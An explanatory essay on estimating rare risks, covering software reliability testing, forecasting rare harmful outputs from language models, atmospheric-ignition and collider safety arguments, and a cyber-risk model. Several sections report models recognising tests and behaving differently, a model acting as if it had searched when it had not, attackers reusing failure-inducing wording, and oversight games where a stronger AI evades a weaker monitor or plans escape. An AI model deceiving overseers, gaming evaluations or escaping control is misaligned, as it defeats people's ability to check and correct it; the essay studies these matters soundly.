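*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) explains why debugging improves reliability more slowly over time. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them helps less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the program's earlier record puts no limit on how bad that fault might be. Littlewood's cautious answer is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only its failure-free operation since the last fix.

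The other approach is redundancy, in which three teams separately write the program from the same specification and a voting mechanism overrules any version that disagrees with the other two. The system fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹² per run. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours, though testers only have to measure a failure rate of one in a million for each version. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the same three versions could have an hourly failure probability anywhere between zero and about one in 100.

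John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is another case of common-cause failure, and the likely cause is human reasoning, since programmers who never meet can still make mistakes on the same hard part of a specification.

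Higher-quality versions might still fail independently, but nobody could confirm it. In one of Butler and Finelli's scenarios, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would estimate the joint failure rate at about one in 33 million hours, which is too low by a factor of more than 300. Experiments can expose strong dependence, but they cannot rule out dependence at the level the requirement demands.

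Critics face the same limits. If a flight computer's makers claim that it fails once in 10 billion hours, nobody could show by testing that it fails once in a billion. Whoever has the burden of proof will therefore lose unless other evidence is allowed, and in practice industry relies heavily on such evidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, sets a reliability target for each safety function. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that it recommends development methods instead of requiring anyone to demonstrate that the software meets the target. They know of very few cases in which a developer has adequately demonstrated this to assessors.

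### Software that can be measured

Butler and Finelli showed that their result depends on how often a system receives inputs. A flight computer receives at least 10 a second, so testing it requires a very large number of trials. For slower systems held to the same requirement, they calculated the expected test time assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second. It falls to about 32 years with one input an hour, 1.3 years with one a day, and 16 days with one a month. They didn't think this would help much in practice, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to check whether each answer is right.

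Many systems also have much easier targets. According to Littlewood, the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in England was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Under the 3/n rule, showing this takes 3,000 trials without a failure, or 4,600 for 99% confidence. Engineers did run extensive statistical tests on the software, but only after the plant had its licence.

Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers should measure software reliability wherever they can, because leaving it out distorts the rest of the analysis. He imagines a system that fails if component C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of one in 100,000 and the backup one in 100. Analysts often enter an absurdly low figure for the program,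 such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the only part worth improving. If the evidence supports only one in 100 for the program, the pair fails at a rate of one in 10,000, ten times as often as C, so money should go to improving the pair first. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough for this decision.

Some programs are small enough for testers to try every possible input. Ashmore gives the example of a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags. It has about 134 million possible inputs, which he says a modest 32-core computer could test within a day. He largely accepts the argument that testing is inadequate for real-time software, where a claim of one failure in a million hours would need 4.6 million hours of testing. No amount of testing helps if the specification is wrong, as it was for the chemical reactor Leveson describes.

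The NASA argument therefore rules out any claim that testing has shown an extremely low failure rate in a system that handles a huge number of inputs. Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing alternatives. Society can accept a failure rate high enough to measure, or rely on something other than experiment, such as a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification.

### Counting failures in AI models

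A language model that answers questions is easier to test than a flight computer, because each conversation can serve as a separate trial and a developer can run thousands at once. If 300,000 test conversations produce no harmful answer, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below one in 100,000 conversations.

But use of the model can grow as easily as testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, a rate of one harmful answer in 100,000 means 10,000 harmful answers daily. To bring the bound down to one a day, the developer would need 3 billion tests with no harmful answers. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, one billion such tests, equal to a full day's use, would give only a 50% chance that the next day has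 no harmful answers. How much this matters depends on the harm, since 10,000 rude answers a day may be tolerable but a single usable recipe for a biological weapon may not be.

The 3/n rule also holds only if testers notice every failure. With this many answers, developers usually have another language model judge them. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. Under Littlewood's rule for repaired programs, the count of failure-free answers also goes back to zero whenever the developer retrains the tested model.

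A more serious problem is the requirement that tests and later use draw their inputs from the same distribution. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a similar distribution is not enough. They describe software with a hidden maintenance mode. A special combination of inputs switches it on, and the program then stops doing its normal job. The maintainers leave maintenance sessions out of the service record, so the record looks clean. If a new customer's inputs occasionally include that combination, the program will sometimes fail, even though all the other inputs match the record.

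People who misuse AI models search for such combinations on purpose. Random testing might hit a certain failure once in a million queries, but an attacker who finds the wording that causes it can use it repeatedly and share it. Even wording that works only once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of working at least once in 3,000 attempts, by the same calculation as the 3/n rule.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

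Researchers have also tried to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by counting. In 2024 Wu and Hilton forecast how often a language model would produce one particular token, which is a word or part of a word. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied broader kinds of behaviour. Their method relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. It may refuse 999 times and comply once. They call the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Researchers with access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each word can calculate this share for a specific answer, so even a test in which the model never gave that answer can show how likely it was.

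The risk is concentrated in the worst queries, and a larger sample will usually contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the worst query's elicitation probability shrinks by roughly the same factor. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps doing so, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. The researchers fitted this trend to the 10 highest values in each test set.

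To check the forecasts, they used a model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used a small sample of queries to forecast the worst query in a larger one. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% did. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones.

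This avoids the 3/n limit by assuming that the trend continues, as a reliability-growth model does. Jones and colleagues could check that assumption, but only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source and left out attackers who adapt to the model.

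Other researchers make failures more common and then correct for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to sample from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and convert the results into an estimate for the original. For a given query, 500 samples are enough to estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000. If 500 samples from the original model contained no failures, they would support only an upper bound of 0.6%.

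Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event through a series of more common ones. To study excessively long answers, they keep the prompts that gave the longest answers, look for similar prompts that give even longer ones, and repeat. If each round keeps the top tenth, four rounds reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. However, a mathematical procedure generates their prompts, and changing it changed the estimates a lot. They say the figures are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use.

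In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took conversations that users had held with an older model, removed the last answer and had the new model write one. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool, and counted again in real traffic after release. The forecast could therefore be checked, unlike a one-in-a-billion claim for a flight computer. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

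The worst error for GPT-5.4 was much larger and concerned how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay and the live system, which engineers may be able to fix. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecasts did better when a rate had changed by at least half, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about.

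OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The method can therefore measure ordinary misbehaviour, but not the rare disasters that dominate the debate about AI risk.

### When the model recognises the test

Statistical testing is also weaker when a system can detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, a clean record bounds the failure rate only in tests the model can recognise. More tests of the same kind will lower that bound without making it more relevant to real use. The maintenance mode had a similar effect, because that record also came from conditions in which the failure did not occur.

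Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 can recognise a test by showing it complete transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, made many of the tests recognisable. OpenAI reports that the model labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, almost the same rate as for real ones, which is a strong point in favour of the replay method.

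A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so Williams and colleagues also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes out before it answers. Statements that the model was being evaluated appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of cases in real traffic. These figures miss any recognition that the model does not write down.

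Such figures depend partly on how researchers measure test recognition. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that models' rankings on this ability can change when a different model writes the "real use" transcripts. A way of asking whether a transcript comes from a test can work well for one model but do little better than chance for another.

Researchers also disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence. In a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to openly available reasoning models in 2026 and found small effects at most. A third group found that the effect could go in either direction,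 depending on the model. If so, testers cannot correct for recognition by assuming that a model always behaves worse outside tests than in them.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that an outside evaluator declined to say whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model remarked so often that it was being tested. Who has the burden of proof determines whether this missing assessment counts against release or in the developer's favour.

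## The atomic bomb and the particle collider: when the safety argument may be wrong

Physicists have twice had to assess in advance whether an experiment might destroy the world. Some of them asked whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere, and members of the public later asked whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Engineers can learn how often a flight computer fails by recording its failures, but nobody can collect such a record for an experiment that might destroy the world, so the physicists argued from theory.

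### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of theorists in Berkeley to work out whether an atomic bomb was possible. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller worried that the heat of the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing energy that would fuse more of them until the whole atmosphere had burned. Diario Las Américas' *La lección que la inteligencia artificial no quiere aprender*, an opinion column about AI, recounts that Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to discuss this with his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, and Teller soon accepted that the air would not burn.

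Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in an August 1946 report, a year after the first bomb test, Trinity. A fire spreads only if the burning region gains more energy than it loses. In very hot air, fusing nuclei release energy, but they also pass energy to the electrons around them, which radiate it as light. Air is so transparent that most of this light escapes. The physicists therefore compared the rates of energy gain and loss at each temperature.

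Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the physicists chose the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that every collision between nuclei caused a reaction, and that each reaction released as much energy as the most energetic plausible one. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature, although only by a small factor at around 100 billion degrees.

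A bomb would have to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to such a temperature. By their calculation, this would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of material, with all the energy going into the air. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. In a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose energy to the light passing through it, which would help to stop the reaction.

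This argument needs no probabilities because it provides a bound. If the losses exceed the gains under the worst assumptions, they also exceed them under the true ones. But the physicists mentioned a remote possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1951 Teller asked another physicist, Gregory Breit, to redo the calculation from first principles, and Breit had reached the same conclusion by the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952.

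### Three in a million

People often repeat that Compton put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, a figure from his 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Kent (2003), *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

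Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could derive such a number. Bethe rejected it twice. In 1976 he said Buck had misunderstood everything, and in 2000 he suggested, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account. If so, the figure is some evidence of the risk Compton was willing to accept, but not of the actual risk.

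Copying has made the number even less reliable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives the figure as three in 100,000. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, News Sniffer's copy of a Guardian report, gives it as one in three million, which is smaller by a factor of 90.

Even as a threshold, three in a million is less cautious than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size means 6,900 expected deaths. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Compton also told Buck it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind, so he probably didn't think he was gambling with thousands of lives.

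### Collisions that have already happened

A particle collider drives beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), someone wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether the collider might create a black hole. People later had the same worry about the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. They also feared that a collision might make a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert every nucleus it touched into more of the same. Or it might tip empty space into a lower energy state, and the change would spread outwards at the speed of light.

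The physicists' main answer was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), written by physicists assembled to assess the collider, points out that some of these collisions have more energy than any the LHC can produce. If such collisions could destroy planets, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago.

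The 3/n rule applies to the Moon's survival, which amounts to a series of tests without a failure. Under the most pessimistic assumptions in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues wrote for Brookhaven, the Moon has been through the equivalent of about 100,000 ten-year runs of RHIC. With 95% confidence, its survival shows only that the chance of disaster in one such run is below three in 100,000. The reviewers used a bound of one in 100,000. Kent pointed out that if the risk were that high, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. Under more favourable assumptions, their bound fell to two in 100 billion.

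The analogy with cosmic rays is also imperfect. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target, so whatever it creates flies off at great speed and may pass through a planet without doing anything. In a collider the beams meet head-on, and the debris can be slow enough to stay on Earth. For strangelets, a second group of physicists therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in newly forming stars and make them explode, and astronomers can count exploding stars. From that count, the group put the risk at no more than two in 100 million over RHIC's ten years.

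For black holes at the LHC, Giddings and Mangano built an argument in 2008 with three layers:

- Established theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped similar black holes made by cosmic rays, and it has survived them.
- If it neither evaporated nor kept a charge, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or grow so fast that similar ones would already have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

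Each layer of the safety argument matters only if the ones before it are wrong. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, without giving a probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰. Human arguments are probably not reliable enough to support a number that small.

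### How small is small enough?

The Brookhaven reviewers first described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, and said they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. They also stressed that they found the theoretical case against strangelets convincing by itself. Kent did not dispute that case. He objected that Brookhaven and others had presented the bounds as sufficient reassurance, and that the laboratory apparently never sought new authorisation after the reviewers revised their paper.

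Kent tested a bound by treating it as the true risk and asking whether anyone would still go ahead. With about 6 billion people alive, a two in 100 million risk of killing everyone corresponds to an average of 120 deaths, and a one in 100,000 risk to 60,000. Kent thought that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. He then looked at British rules for nuclear waste, which required operators to keep reducing the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people until it was below one in a million. Scaled up to the whole population, this becomes a limit of about one in 10¹⁵ a year, even without counting future generations.

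Alvaro de Rújula, who led the second group, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. His objection has some basis, because a bound is not an estimate, and the true risk may well be zero. But the physicists had offered the bound itself as reassurance. Others involved proposed comparing the risk with that of a giant asteroid impact, which Kent put at up to one in 100 million a year. He didn't accept that an unavoidable risk justifies adding an avoidable one. He conceded that the benefits of the research could justify the added risk, but then the laboratory would have to make that case openly.

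Kent wanted governments to agree on a risk threshold before such experiments and to bring in experts with no stake in the result. At Brookhaven, the designers' side supplied the evidence first, but physicists chosen by the laboratory also judged whether it was strong enough.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out a problem with all such figures. A calculated probability of disaster holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound, with ¬A meaning that it is not. Then

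P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

In words, this is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, plus the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. A safety report provides only the first of these four probabilities, P(X | A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, and one such argument in 1,000 has a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The sum is

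10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000001,

or one in a million. This is 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report had said one in a trillion instead, the total would hardly change.

An estimate of one flawed argument in 1,000 may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research on medical journals suggesting that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also counted about 30 steps in the strangelet argument based on exploding stars. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

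Analysts usually consider parameter and model uncertainty, but Ord and colleagues argue that this leaves out errors in the underlying theory and mistakes in calculation. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age, at 20 to 40 million years, because the theory of his day did not include radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

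Their example of a failed model comes from the same weapons programme that had studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory and knew the stakes were high, but they had wrongly treated one form of lithium as almost inert. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

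The collider arguments had a gap too. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because even if such disasters were common, anyone alive to check would find their planet intact. They used the date of the Earth's formation to correct for this and calculated an upper bound on the risk of one in a trillion a year. The conclusion held, but RHIC had by then been running for five years, and its reviewers had missed the gap.

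A second argument can reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But two arguments can share a cause of failure, as the reactor's two pumps can. Kent warned that the collider bounds relied on some of the same physics as the theoretical arguments they were meant to back up.

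### Can this make anything look dangerous?

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not turn every activity into a threat to the world, even though no argument is certain to be sound. For example, they say, nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

A further limit lies in the term P(X | ¬A). Finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't show that the disaster will happen. It only removes a reason for thinking that it won't. How much this matters depends on how plausible the disaster was without the argument. With a reported risk of one in a billion and a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, the results are:

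| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The formula therefore inflates a risk only if someone assumes a fairly large chance of disaster given a flawed argument (the first column), and Ord and colleagues admit that this number is the hardest to estimate. They still put the burden of proof on the LHC's defenders. If society would accept an average of 1,000 deaths, and only one argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without a further argument. A physicist could answer that the figure should be far lower, because several unlikely things must all be true before a collider can destroy the Earth. The two sides would then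 disagree about how plausible the disaster was to begin with, which the formula cannot settle.

The possibility that an argument is flawed can also lower a risk estimate. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at 90%, but it has an even chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it is. The total risk is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 48%.

### Two lessons for AI

Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from the physicists' example. In September 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* used the example to challenge warnings of AI catastrophe. One such warning came from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He said that within six to 12 months AI agents might take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers. The commentary calls for serious investigation of such claims, but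 argues that an outcome's severity is little guide to its probability, so experts who raise the alarm owe the public unusually strong evidence.

The events of 1942 only partly support this. Teller had a specific mechanism and a rough calculation, which turned out to be wrong, and that was enough for his colleagues to investigate whether the air would burn. Stopping the bomb project would surely have taken much more. A warning can therefore justify an investigation with much less evidence than it would need to justify a halt, and "extraordinary evidence" is a reasonable demand only for a halt.

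*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that higher stakes lower the bar for taking a warning seriously. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA dismissed engineers' concerns about the launch. One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. The reply is that this problem arises only with tiny probabilities, and the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. People do claim probabilities that high, but the two sides dispute whether those claims are right.

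The other lesson is that the designers did the calculation before the test. Tegmark, who had worked on the collider bounds, wants AI companies to do the same. Engels, Tegmark and colleagues propose the "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of an artificial superintelligence (a hypothetical system that surpasses people at everything). They also try to show how someone might calculate it.

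They studied games in which a weaker AI model, the Guard, tries to stop a stronger one, the Houdini, from evading oversight. In one game, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard looks for it. In another, the Houdini plays an AI that is trying to escape from a company. They used the results to give each model a skill rating like those used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in 11. They then fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability.

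People could chain such models, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, skill rises in step with general ability, and the target is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. A single check then succeeds 9% of the time. If two checks each cover half the gap, each succeeds 50% of the time, and both succeed 25% of the time. If four checks each cover a quarter of the gap, each succeeds 76% of the time, and all four succeed 33% of the time.

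Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to estimate the best achievable success rate for overseeing a system 400 points more capable than its first overseer. The rate was 9.4% for the escape game, 10% for the hidden flaw, 13.5% for a deception game called Mafia, and 51.7% for a debate game in which a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. PC Gamer reported that Tegmark had calculated the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90%.

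These figures are far from a measured risk of losing control. The models were told to play a part, and Engels and colleagues note that planning an escape in a game is very different from carrying one out. They present the work as a first step and say more realistic games would give a better estimate. Multiplying the success rates also assumes that the checks are independent. If one model deceives its overseer and is then trusted to check the next, a single failure can defeat all the later checks.

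The physicists could derive a bound from an accepted theory. When they did not know how readily nitrogen reacts, they used nuclear physics to find the largest plausible value and showed that even this was too low to ignite the atmosphere. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how training determines what a model will do once it is more capable than its overseers, so they have no agreed worst case to put into a calculation. They also have no evidence comparable to the Moon's survival over billions of years, because nature provides no such record for superintelligent systems.

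Without such a theory, the argument is also much more likely to be flawed. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance of losing control, but the argument behind that figure has a one-in-ten chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of losing control is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, and it would be about the same if the developer had calculated one in a billion. A more precise calculation would help very little until the argument itself was more reliable.

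## AI-assisted cyber attacks: a risk model built from expert estimates

Police forces and security firms publish figures on how often criminals attack companies' computers and how much the attacks cost, so risk estimates can start from a record of past events, which nobody has for superintelligent systems. SaferAI used this record to build nine numerical models of how AI changes the damage from cyber attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents the results, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the general method.

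The SaferAI team began by criticizing AI companies for managing risk by testing what a model can do and adding safeguards once it passes a set level of capability. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a capability is a hazard, not a risk. Unless someone estimates the harm it leads to, nobody can say how much a safeguard reduces that harm, or whether the reduction is enough.

### Choosing the scenarios

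SaferAI sorted cyber attacks by attacker, target and type of attack. The attackers fall into five levels, from hobbyists to the top units of the most capable states. With help from four cybersecurity experts, the team picked nine combinations. In one, an amateur tricks a small company into paying an invoice to the wrong account. Others include a criminal gang locking a company's files and demanding a ransom, and a state unit cutting off a region's electricity.

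The team kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This was a sensible use of limited time, but nobody can therefore generalise from these nine scenarios to cyber crime as a whole. The scenarios are also narrow, because the team often tightened a definition to make the estimates more accurate. The ransomware scenario described below causes about $100 million of damage a year, while estimates for all cyber crime are in the hundreds of billions.

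For each scenario, the team calculated

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

AI could increase any of these factors by allowing more people to attempt an attack, helping existing criminals work faster, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or making a successful attack more costly for the victim. Keeping the factors separate lets analysts see which of these effects matters most.

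### One scenario without AI

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios. In it, a gang of roughly ten people with about $1 million breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data and locks its files. The gang demands money to unlock the files and keep the data private. SaferAI first estimated the damage such gangs would do without AI, mostly from figures that predate criminals' widespread use of it.

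Nobody knows how many such gangs there are. The team assumed that about 700 groups and individuals carry out ransomware attacks with tools supplied by larger criminal organisations, and that 200 of them are gangs of the right size. It then assumed that 40% of these gangs attack companies of this size, 40% of those both steal data and lock files, and 29% of that group break in by the route the scenario specifies. This leaves about 10 gangs. The published figures behind these shares vary widely, from 30% to 96% for the share of ransomware cases that involve data theft. With 96% instead of 40%, the team would have arrived at 22 gangs.

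The team estimated the yearly number of attempts in three ways: about 150 from a gang's working time, 350 from known successes, and 400 from the income a gang presumably needs to stay together. It settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. However, the team assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed to get 350 and 400, while its own calculation put the success rate at 6.4%. At that rate, the two figures would be about 550 and 625, both above the top of the range.

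The 6.4% comes from a chain of nine steps. The gang has to get into the network (60%), run its own programs there (50%), gain higher access rights (70%), find its way around (85%), spread to other machines (65%), collect data (90%), keep control from outside (90%), copy the data out (85%) and lock the files (80%):

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.064.

Each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have succeeded, so the percentages can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent. The calculation does assume that every step either works or fails completely, and that one failure ends the attack.

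A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in repairs and lost business. The team also put the average ransom at $550,000 and assumed that 30% of victims pay, which adds $165,000. The total is about $0.8 million per attack, so the expected damage is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The team checked part of this against outside data. The team's estimates imply that the ten gangs collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If everyone who carries out ransomware attacks earned as much per person, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million. The research company Chainalysis reported $813 million for 2024. The two figures are reassuringly close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage. The check also couldn't reveal an error in the number of attempts if an opposite error in the success rate cancelled it out.

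### Benchmark scores as indicators of risk

To estimate how AI changes these factors, SaferAI used benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that test what an AI model can do. The team examined more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because they relied on multiple-choice questions or had a language model mark the answers. It kept Cybench, which consists of about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which consists of about 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

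The team then linked each factor to one of the benchmarks. Some of the links are weak. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, for example, and Murray and colleagues say ransom size probably has little to do with either. They linked ransom size to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, which may affect a gang's bargaining position.

The method also assumes that the tasks have a fixed order of difficulty, and that a model able to solve one task can solve all the easier ones. Real models don't behave like this. In the best BountyBench result the team knew of, an OpenAI model solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, counting from the easiest. To place the model on its scale, the team added up these ranks to get 113, then counted how many tasks, starting from the easiest, it could include before their ranks totaled more than 113. The first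 14 total 105, so the team treated the model as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. The model had solved only two of those 14, and three harder ones.

### How the experts gave their estimates

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The team asked them to estimate how likely the gang would be to succeed at a given step if an AI model could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. It asked this for five levels of difficulty and ten factors, so each expert had to produce 50 sets of estimates.

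The team used the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). For each question, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. For example, an expert might estimate that a step is 70% likely to succeed and be 80% confident that the true figure is between 50% and 85%. People asked directly for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow, and letting them choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce this.

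After the first round, the experts met online to discuss their reasons. People with strong forecasting records led the discussion. The experts then gave their second and final estimates. The whole exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks.

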